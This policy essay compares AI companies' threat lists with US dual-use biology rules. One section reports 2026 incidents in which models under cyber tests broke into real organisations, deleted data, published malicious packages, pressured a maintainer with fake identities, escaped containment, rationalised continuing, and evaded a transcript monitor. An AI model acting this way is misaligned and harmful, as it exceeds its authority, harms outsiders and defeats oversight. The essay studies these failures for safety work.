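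In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares amount to about 1.2 million and about 560,000 people a week.

By these estimates, a small change in how a model responds to people in crisis, for better or worse, affects more than a million of them each week. The estimates are not evidence that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so its estimates could change considerably.

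### Applying OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has not said which of its five criteria persuasion fails, and it has not published a similar assessment of harm to users. But the wording of the criteria indicates which ones each harm would have trouble meeting.

Persuasion and harm to chatbot users are both *plausible* threats, which requires only a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. A manipulated election could bring to power a government that starts a war, although that path is long and uncertain. The path is shorter for chatbot users, since a model could worsen the condition of many vulnerable people at once.

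Whether persuasion and harm to users are *measurable* depends on what a test has to predict. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness under the old framework, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured it precisely. But OpenAI requires tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and the field experiment suggests that a score from a persuasive conversation is a poor guide to influence in everyday use. Similarly, the company can check whether a reply to a suicidal person follows clinical advice, but it cannot easily tell how many deaths a bad reply would cause.

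Persuasion most clearly fails the *severe* criterion, which is the one OpenAI points to in its explanation. The framework measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A covert campaign that swung an election would seriously harm a democracy, but it would not count as severe unless violence or economic collapse followed.

It is less clear whether harm to users qualifies. The framework does not require thousands of deaths to happen in one event, so deaths spread over months could in principle count. If a model's replies led to the death of one in every 500 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, 2,400 people would die. Nobody has evidence of a rate near that, and the lawsuits involve far fewer deaths, but the example shows that the harm could become severe without any single disaster.

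The *net new* criterion is a greater obstacle for harm to users. It depends on whether the outcome was already possible with the tools of 2021, and people suffered from suicidal thoughts and delusions long before chatbots. OpenAI could argue in any given case that something else could have caused the harm. Persuasion has a better chance of passing because the criterion also covers scale and cost. Although propaganda is old, software that can outperform a professional canvasser in thousands of conversations at once is new.

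Finally, a harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*. This excludes the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI could withdraw within days, and probably most persuasion, since opinions drift back and campaigns can respond. Suicide is harder to classify. If the "outcome" is the total number of deaths, the harm looks remediable, because the company can stop further deaths by correcting the model. A single death is irremediable but far too small in scale to count as severe.

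The severity criterion excludes persuasion, the last criterion excludes flattery, and the novelty criterion is the main barrier to including suicide and psychosis. As OpenAI intended, the criteria reserve its strongest measures for sudden and enormous disasters. They are much less suited to a product with hundreds of millions of users, where a moderate harm to a tiny share of people can add up to a large one.

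### Harms that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that such harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes a "decisive" path from an "accumulative" one. On the decisive path, a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, destroys humanity's prospects. Most company frameworks focus on events like this or smaller versions of them.

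The accumulative path begins with harms that society could survive one at a time. Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, each of which makes the others harder to deal with. For example, people who no longer trust the news are slower to believe warnings about a cyberattack, and a government weakened by economic trouble is slower to repair the damage. Society gradually loses its ability to recover, until a shock it would once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse for which no single AI system is responsible.

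If this is right, a framework that examines each threat separately has a structural weakness. Each harm in the scenario could fail OpenAI's criteria on its own because it is too small or still reparable, even though the harms together are severe enough to meet the criteria and cannot be undone. The marginal-risk requirement makes this worse by allowing the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

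The argument shows that such a path is possible, but not how likely it is. Regulators also respond to harms, companies fix their products, and people learn to distrust a source that has misled them. The persuasion experiments offer some evidence against the simplest kind of accumulation. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants each week and found no clear sign that the covert effect grew, and people likely to encounter the argument more often did not change their minds more. But those results cover one opinion over eight weeks, and Kasirzadeh is concerned with many harms interacting over years.

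It is also hard to set a threshold for accumulating harm. A company can say in advance what its model must be able to do to count as a biological danger, but nobody knows how much lost trust is too much. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore supports monitoring harms across many models and companies more strongly than adding "accumulating harm" to one company's list. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress would help with this monitoring if the company published them regularly and used the same method each time.

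### Do other safeguards cover these harms?

Companies reply that they still address harms their frameworks leave out. OpenAI relies on the Model Spec, usage policies, safety training and features such as parental controls. This reply has some merit, because OpenAI has acted on such harms without needing to include them in its *Preparedness Framework*. It investigates influence operations and publishes reports on those it disrupts. After the October 2025 changes to GPT-5, it reported that 91% of the model's replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm met its standards, up from 77%. It also added emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for new models.

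These usage policies mostly restrict what customers do, so they don't protect users from persuasion that originates with the developer, which controls the model's instructions. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, an incident that Velez and colleagues cite as a reason for their experiment. The experiment suggests that users would notice crude attempts like this and that subtle ones would have little effect, but users should not have to rely on that for protection.

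The record on harm to users is worse. In the GPT-4o case, training caused the problem, and the tests OpenAI relied on to catch it did not measure the relevant behaviour. In August 2025, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training weakened. People in distress may be especially likely to have such conversations.

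Protections for teenagers have also failed and been revised. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, with alerts for parents if a teenager seemed to be in danger, and launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. That October, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested the new product and called it an unacceptable risk, with failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A report found that the alerts had not worked as intended (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Tests by critics show that this safeguard could fail at its intended task, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. At the end of the month, OpenAI announced further limits for teenagers on practical information about weapons and promised a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026,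 *ChatGPT teen safety*).

The companies are therefore right that they have other ways to deal with these harms, but OpenAI made its most important improvements after release, often after public criticism or a lawsuit. Adding a category for emotional harm to the *Preparedness Framework* might not have changed this, because the framework's threshold of thousands of deaths would still have allowed the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

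A lower threshold with a clear consequence would have had a better chance. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measured results look good. Frameworks contain if-then commitments like this one, but OpenAI made it in a blog post, outside the framework that California law requires it to follow.

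## Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems in 2026

OpenAI's main list included cyberattacks, as most companies' lists did, though it left out persuasion and emotional harm. But the lists did not cover the way AI models came to attack real organisations in 2026. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and nobody had asked them to attack anyone outside the exercise.

### The incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

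All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, where a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking so they can measure everything the model can do. The same outside partner built all four exercises. The instructions did not name the systems that were off limits. They stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

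- Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had a similar name. It downloaded the company's data and deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real.
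- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had deliberately given the models internet access. They ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so once. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

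Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### What the investigations found

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. It argued that Claude had been wrong about its surroundings and arguably had good reason to be.

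In September Anthropic said it should not have used Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now blamed two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic reached this view partly by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but when Anthropic restarted that model too, it continued the attack on most attempts.

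AISI replayed its own incident in a similar way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically summarises a model's earlier work so that the model can keep going. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation and, separately, asked it about the attack.

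With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but with all 16 edits it still attacked in every run. A safety test that relied on asking the model whether the attack was acceptable would therefore have been falsely reassuring. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

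Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 clearly invalid justifications, and every one they found in the models' answers supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too.

The team ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem went beyond one model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, OpenAI's Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, including three newer Claude models, did so in 1% of runs or fewer.

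These rates are hard to interpret. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were taking an alignment test, so they may have behaved well because they thought someone was checking. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs. Astra's rate may mislead in the opposite direction, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

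Neither investigation found a single cause, but Anthropic identified one training decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which received extra training on impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake.

Test design was another factor in some of AISI's runs, where a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. But the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

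### Whether the frameworks covered these incidents

Most cyber scenarios in company frameworks, including OpenAI's, begin with a malicious actor. In the 2026 incidents, only testers directed the models. AISI warned that harm may arise "not only when people deliberately misuse publicly available models" but also when agents in research settings exceed their authority.

This difference matters in practice because companies choose safeguards to suit their scenarios. Filters on a released model stop a malicious customer, but testers turn them off. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The if-then structure has a similar gap, because a company usually learns that a model has crossed a capability threshold by testing it. Safeguards that depend on the result come too late to protect anyone from the test.

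This route could reasonably be considered already listed, because several frameworks have a category for misaligned AI or loss of control, which needs no malicious user. On this view, the testers did their job badly. Anthropic's September assessment gives some support to this view, saying that the incidents are more severe than earlier ones but "do not represent categorically new failure modes", and that they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Mythos 5 also tried to get past the limits of its environment outside hacking exercises, in 59% of runs on simulated coding and data tasks.

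This argument is strongest for Google DeepMind, which lists misalignment, and for Anthropic, which lists misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It is weaker for OpenAI, which names loss of control only in its legal framework, where the tiers are mostly exploratory. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also presents the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as separate developments, so the company did not treat the break-in as crossing the threshold. The argument fails for Meta, because its December 2025 list has no heading for AI systems acting on their own.

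Even at Anthropic, having a suitable threat category did not lead anyone to the right scenario. In July the company conceded that an exercise containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk" and that it needed to change how it models such threats. It had begun a large effort to strengthen its security in April, but admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "what this work missed was evaluations". Its pre-release tests had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no legitimate solution.

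The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests resulted from poor execution, but AISI staff had chosen to allow internet access in theirs. They had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by AISI's account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". They expected the models to download tools but did not anticipate that one would target real people. Following the test plan more carefully would not have corrected this failure to identify a hazard.

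These incidents do not show that the frameworks needed another category. The known damage was far below the level of harm the frameworks are meant to address. A scenario about tests and training under an existing category would have been enough to make developers ask what a model might do if it escaped the test or training environment.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It then introduced a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also required its testing partners to run cyber tests without internet access by default, and said they should check beforehand that the environment is sealed and the task solvable. Partners must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet can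 be false.

The older monitoring was inadequate. An existing monitor that reviews transcripts after the event flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor treated everything as simulated because of the model's written reasoning. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half of the actions.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's "kill switch" failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company paused work again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. This second escape happened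 during training, so a scenario limited to cybersecurity tests would not have covered it.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models in environments with no live internet connection. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

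OpenAI also wants any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) to have a written safety argument before it continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out OpenAI's early guidelines and says a framework to codify them is in progress.

Both companies changed their procedures, but neither had published a revised list by early November. Starting with procedures was sensible for this kind of failure, because a sealed test environment can contain a model even if nobody predicted its behaviour. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

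However, sealing off a model is only practical in the laboratory, because customers want models that can use the internet. Some of Anthropic's partners also have access to Mythos 5 without its cyber filters, and at the end of August, Anthropic was still writing safety practices for those partners.

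## The seven experiments of concern in US biology policy

AI companies have published threat lists only since 2023, so there has been little time to learn what the lists miss. US oversight of biology has a longer record. In 2012 the federal government began reviewing dual-use research of concern, life sciences research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. Its rule covered a project only if it involved one of 15 named pathogens or toxins and could be expected to have one of seven named effects. Critics have since pointed to worrying research that this rule would miss, including the experiment that helped start the debate.

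### Mousepox and the Fink report

In 2001, Australian researchers were trying to control wild mice with a contraceptive vaccine made by adding a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox. It also killed 60% of mice vaccinated against the disease, as Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) recount in *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification using annotated sequences*. Some people feared that the published paper could serve as a blueprint for a smallpox virus that defeats vaccination, according to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (2025).

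The researchers called the result "a complete surprise". Other scientists later argued that earlier studies of the gene and of related viruses had "fully predicted" it. If specialists disagree, even afterwards, about whether a result was predictable, a rule that depends on researchers foreseeing their results will sometimes fail.

Harris, in *Dual-Use Threats*, suggests that few people outside the field would have noticed the paper without the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that killed five people soon afterwards. By then the US National Academy of Sciences had already convened a panel on the misuse of biotechnology, partly because of the mousepox result. Gerald Fink, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired it. The panel released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report, in October 2003, and the published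 volume is dated 2004. It proposed extra review for seven "experiments of concern", which would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
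- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The Fink report did not tie these experiments to named pathogens, so the mousepox work would have qualified under the first and third headings. The panel said the seven types reflected current dangers and that later threats would require additions to the list. Review would begin at institutions that already followed the safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, but the panel wanted it to reach private companies eventually.

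### How an agent list entered the policy

A new federal advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, took up the idea and in 2007 proposed a general test. Researchers would ask whether their work could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The board admitted that this judgement would be subjective, so it added seven categories of effect, similar to Fink's, as signs that a project might meet the test. The list was illustrative at this stage.

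NIH tried the board's approach on research in its own laboratories. According to Harris, one review of past projects flagged 101 of 3,444 for a closer look, and another flagged 12 of 734. Experts then decided that only two projects met the definition. NIH staff reported that the reviews cost nothing extra and did not slow research. A review can therefore stay small without a list of pathogens, at least at a well-staffed institution. But NIH was judging its own work, and the low count could also mean that the reviewers were lenient.

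The government adopted a wider policy only after another controversy forced it to act. In 2011 officials learned that two research groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. NIH had funded the work without considering how others might misuse it. The United States Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) followed in March. Funding agencies first had to identify projects that involved one of 15 listed agents and that produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven listed effects. They then decided whether each of those projects met a version of the board's general definition. If a project did, the agency worked out a plan to reduce the risk, which could mean changing the experiment, adding security or, as a last resort, withdrawing funding.

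The 15 agents include the viruses that cause smallpox and Ebola, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, highly pathogenic bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. All come from the select agent list, a longer list of pathogens and toxins that US law lets people hold only under strict rules.

The 2012 version also narrowed the seven effects. The board's last category covered creating "a novel pathogenic agent or toxin" as well as recreating an extinct one. The 2012 category covers only eradicated or extinct agents that are already among the 15, so it excludes new pathogens, which by definition cannot be on a list of known ones.

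In 2014 a second policy required research institutions to review such work themselves, using the same two lists. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) shows that the office had asked whether to widen the scope. Eleven comments favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured expansion. One suggested dropping the agent list and reviewing all research with any of the seven effects. The office kept the lists because reviewing research for misuse would be new to many institutions, and it promised to consider expansion once they had some experience. Officials began a formal evaluation in 2022, when the agent list still had the same 15 entries.

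### What the double condition leaves out

The policy covers a project only if it matches at least one entry on each list. Adding entries to either list therefore brings in more research, whereas adding a second list excludes projects that match only the first. If *A* is the set of projects with a listed agent and *E* is the set with a listed effect, the policy covers *A* ∩ *E*, which can't be larger than the smaller set.

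Requiring projects to meet several conditions can quickly reduce the number that get reviewed. Suppose that 100 projects deserve review and that 80 of them meet any given condition. If the conditions are unrelated, 64 projects meet two of them (100 × 0.8 × 0.8) and about 51 meet three. The real policies had more than two conditions. The 2012 policy applied only to unclassified research that the federal government funded or conducted. The 2014 policy also applied to privately funded projects, but only at institutions that received federal money for life sciences. It covered only research that directly involved the agents in unweakened form, which left out computer modelling and work on isolated genes.

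Three cases show the effect of the agent list. The first is the mousepox experiment. In the second, scientists built an infectious horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published the work in 2018. The third is a hypothetical project to make H2N2 influenza, which has already caused one pandemic, more virulent or easier to spread. The table shows how each would fare at an institution that the policies covered.

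| Case | One of the 15 agents? | One of the seven effects, if the agent were listed? | Review required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox made deadlier to vaccinated mice | No | Yes: more harmful, and able to overcome immunity | No |
| Horsepox virus built from synthetic DNA | No | Yes, if the virus counts as extinct | No |
| H2N2 influenza made more virulent or transmissible | No | Yes: more harmful, or easier to spread | No |

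All three fail the agent condition, though they meet the other one. The bird flu experiments that prompted the 2012 policy would have met both conditions, so the government's list covered the most recent controversy better than the one that began the debate.

Research on mousepox and horsepox could also lead to a listed harm, even though neither virus is on the list. Smallpox is among the 15 agents, and the main worry in both cases was that someone could apply the same knowledge to it. The scientists worked with a less dangerous relative, which is normally the safer choice, but this put their projects outside a rule based on the organism studied.

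A US pharmaceutical company paid for the horsepox work, which shows a second gap in the two policies. A company that took no federal money could have ignored both, even if they had listed horsepox. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* notes that government now provides less than half of US life sciences funding, so a longer agent list would still leave much research uncovered.

Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) give the H2N2 example in *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* and write that such work would not require enhanced federal oversight. That is true of the two policies with agent lists, but a separate 2017 framework, which relied on a general test, might have covered the project if the US health department had funded it.

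### The case against agent lists

The government had received warnings about agent lists well before 2012. In 2006, a National Academies panel under Stanley Lemon and David Relman reported on how biology might change future threats. It urged policymakers to recognise "the limitations inherent in any agent-specific threat list" (quoted in Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, 2025), and to consider the properties that make a pathogen dangerous and how new technology could alter them. The panel thought it futile to predict exactly how a terrorist or hostile state would misuse biology. After this, the gap for unlisted pathogens was an excluded harm, because officials knew that a list of agents would leave out dangerous research, even if they had not thought of horsepox.

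Relman developed the criticism with the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall. They examined the select agent list, which then had about 80 entries, and found that many of its agents rarely cause human disease (Casadevall and Relman, 2010). HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis were absent, although both have done enormous damage. They wanted officials to explain such choices, since the exact criteria were not public, but they did not want these two pathogens added.

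They also argued that an organism can become more dangerous without changing, because the danger depends on the people exposed, and that a fixed entry cannot reflect this. The smallpox virus would have made a poor weapon when almost everyone was vaccinated against it, but it became a much greater threat after vaccination stopped. Polio could follow the same course if countries eradicate it and then stop vaccinating.

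Their broader worry was that a list breeds complacency by suggesting that anything absent from it matters less, when the greatest threats to health have often been unexpected. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, applied this argument to the 2012 policy and compared it to "searching under the lamppost", where people look because the light is good, even if the lost object is unlikely to be there. They pointed out that experts gave little or no warning before Zika emerged as a pandemic threat. Zika is an imperfect example, because it spread naturally and no review of laboratory research would have stopped it. But it does show that experts are poor at predicting the next dangerous microbe, which they must do to write an agent list.

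Millett and colleagues complain that lists of organisms are "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. H2N2 is an example of a list being too specific, since US officials listed two kinds of influenza but not others that could be as harmful. Export controls on "SARS-related coronaviruses" are too ambiguous. The phrase may cover the virus that causes COVID-19, so the controls could have delayed research on vaccines and treatments when that virus was already spreading worldwide. The US Department of Commerce clarified what its rule meant, but the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate their export controls, did not.

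Modern biology makes such problems more common. Scientists often combine parts of several organisms, for example in gene therapies and vaccines, and the result may not belong to any listed species. Knowing which organism a part came from is also not enough to tell whether it is dangerous, because nearly 70% of the features that help bacteria cause disease, called virulence factors, also occur in harmless organisms.

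Officials can also be slow to add a pathogen they know about. In 2010 researchers identified a form of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* that causes a disease like anthrax. It joined the select agent list in 2016, and many similar lists elsewhere still lacked it in 2023, according to Millett and colleagues. It was also missing from the research policies' 15 agents, as listed by Godbold and colleagues that year. Adding it required no foresight, because the evidence had been published and the bacterium closely resembled one already on the select agent list.

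In a 2009 survey of life scientists by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, more than two-thirds of those who reported that their own work had dual-use potential did research that would fall outside the 2012 policy. This is good evidence that the policy was narrow but weaker evidence that it missed serious dangers. Much of biology has some potential for misuse, and the policy was meant to cover only the small part that could cause severe harm. NIH's experts, for example, dismissed nearly every project that their first screening had flagged. The survey would be more informative if someone had also judged how dangerous the excluded projects were.

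These critics are not fully independent. Relman co-chaired the 2006 panel and co-wrote the 2010 article with Casadevall, who also co-wrote the 2018 article. Casadevall also sat on the committee behind the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, which found in 2017 that the policies missed concerns in newer fields such as synthetic biology and genome editing. But that committee had 11 other members, and anyone can check the mousepox and H2N2 examples against the text of the policies.

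### Harm to research on listed agents

Adding more pathogens to the list in response to these criticisms could hinder research. The 2017 committee concluded that the rules missed other concerns and might also restrict work on listed agents more than security required. Casadevall and Relman suspected that capable scientists would avoid listed organisms in favour of subjects with less paperwork. They searched a database of medical papers and found 1,049 on the anthrax toxin and 171 on the capsule that surrounds the anthrax bacterium. Both matter to the disease, but researchers could study the toxin with an unlisted strain, while work on the capsule required a listed one. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because scientists may have had other reasons to prefer the toxin.

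Restrictions could also slow the response to an outbreak. Laboratories in many countries shared samples quickly during the 2003 SARS epidemic and helped contain it within months. Casadevall and Relman doubted that this would have been possible if the SARS virus had been a select agent, because laboratories would have lost time working out their legal duties.

Casadevall and Relman therefore recommended cutting the select agent list to a handful of the most problematic organisms. This agrees with part of the case for short lists in AI frameworks, where each added category also has drawbacks. But they wanted a short list for the heaviest restrictions and a better way of assessing everything else.

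### Where agent lists work well

Lists are well suited to controlling physical access. Eddy's *Sequence based classification of Select Agents* reports a study group's finding that the select agent rules are meant to restrict access to known agents. An inspector can check whether a laboratory holds a listed organism and whether the laboratory has registered. Restricting access is most useful for agents that are hard to find in nature, such as the smallpox and Ebola viruses. It is less useful for the anthrax bacterium, which people can recover from infected animals.

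Criminal law needs the same precision. Prosecutors can prove unauthorized possession of a named organism much more easily than intent to harm. People also need to know in advance what they may not possess, and a general ban on dangerous microbes would leave that unclear. According to Harris, the US health department fined 19 laboratories a total of more than $2.4 million under the select agent rules between 2003 and 2015.

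Institutions can also easily tell whether an agent list applies to them. A university safety officer can compare a grant application with 15 names in minutes. The general test requires a prediction, and Imperiale and Casadevall, who also criticize lists, consider the phrase "reasonably anticipated" too subjective for most scientists, reviewers and editors to apply. Millett and colleagues show that a researcher could in good faith take the phrase to cover any result that would not be surprising, or only a result whose absence would be surprising. The first reading covers far more research.

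The seven effects depend on the same phrase, though, so the agent list only reduced the number of projects for which anyone had to face the difficulty. Clear scope also doesn't guarantee compliance. In audits from 2006, federal inspectors found at least one violation of the select agent rules at all ten institutions under the agriculture department and at 11 of 15 under the health department.

Reviewers can apply the seven effects without the agent list. Godbold and colleagues report that the three largest funders of life sciences in the United Kingdom check all proposals against the same seven effects, whatever the organism. The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which student teams build biological systems, has required prior approval for all seven experiments of concern since 2019. Neither example shows how many dangerous projects this approach catches.

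A list can also be combined with a catch-all rule. Members of the Australia Group control the export of named pathogens and equipment, and they have agreed to control unlisted items too when they have information that someone may use them for biological weapons. This keeps the certainty of a list for ordinary trade, but the catch-all rule works only if the government receives that information.

### Five guidelines for using lists

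Millett and colleagues would keep lists of organisms for access controls and criminal law. Their objection is to using the same lists to decide which research deserves scrutiny. They advise regulators to start with the purpose of a rule, then work out which biological functions it needs to control, and only then choose a tool. Where the tool is a list, they offer five guidelines:

1. **Choose the right kind of list.** Named organisms or genetic sequences suit law enforcement. A rule that has to anticipate new risks may need a list of functions or a set of broad principles.
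2. **State whether the list is illustrative or exhaustive.** Users should also know the principle behind it.
3. **Update it regularly.** Regulators should follow a transparent process based on evidence, and remove entries as well as add them, for example when a new vaccine reduces a danger.
4. **Decide in advance what will trigger an update.** A virus could join a list of potential pandemic pathogens automatically if tests showed that it binds to human cells strongly enough and that people have no immunity to it.
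5. **Make legitimate science easier.** A list that fits the danger better should place fewer burdens on harmless research.

The 2012 policy did poorly on the first guideline, because it used a list designed to control access to organisms as a filter for research. On the third guideline, officials promised updates "as needed" but set no timetable, and the 15 agents stayed the same for more than a decade. The fourth guideline would have helped most with the anthrax-like bacterium. Under a rule that adds any organism with the same dangerous features as a listed one, regulators would not have needed six years to list it.

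All five guidelines concern the design and upkeep of a list, and none would help find a danger that nobody has noticed. Even an automatic trigger works only after someone has tested the virus. Millett and colleagues expect software that predicts what a genetic sequence does to help with this, although a 2010 National Research Council report concluded that nobody would be able to predict risk from genetic data in the "usefully near future". They also warn that a tool for recognising harmful sequences could help someone design them.

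### How far the comparison with AI holds

The categories in AI safety frameworks are much broader than the entries on an agent list. A company that tests for help with biological weapons has no reason to ignore H2N2 just because nobody has named it. Most of the failures described above happened because officials chose particular organisms, and a category such as "chemical and biological" avoids that problem.

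Two features of the biology policies have close parallels in OpenAI's framework. First, both apply several conditions at once. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the risk meets all five criteria, so a harm that easily satisfies four can fail on the fifth, much as mousepox fails on the agent list. Second, the lists became more fixed over time. The Fink panel expected to add to its seven experiments, and the advisory board used its seven effects as a guide to a general test, but the government made those effects a strict requirement and added a second requirement. In its first framework, OpenAI also called its list incomplete and promised to search for new categories, but it later dropped that promise. Two cases don't establish a rule, but these suggest that calling a list provisional is not enough to keep it open to additions.

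The best defence of agent lists applies poorly to AI. An inspector can look for a pathogen in a freezer, but "loss of control" and "harmful manipulation" are not things anyone can possess. A company can restrict access to a whole model, but not to one category of threat. The argument that lists are easy to use is also weaker for AI. US officials were writing rules for many institutions that had never reviewed research for misuse, whereas a large AI company writes its own framework and employs specialists to apply it. The company still needs precise thresholds for decisions such as withholding a model, and the case for a short list remains strong for those decisions.

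The biology debate is most relevant to the tests within a category. Pannu and colleagues advise developers and governments to evaluate biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, by their capabilities rather than by whether they can help with particular pathogens or threat scenarios. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can design changes that would make a virus spread more easily, whichever virus it is. The researchers took their categories from the research outcomes in US policy and matched each with examples of AI capabilities, which they say are not exhaustive. They accept that pathogen lists set clear boundaries, but think such lists adapt too slowly to new technology and can make people less watchful.

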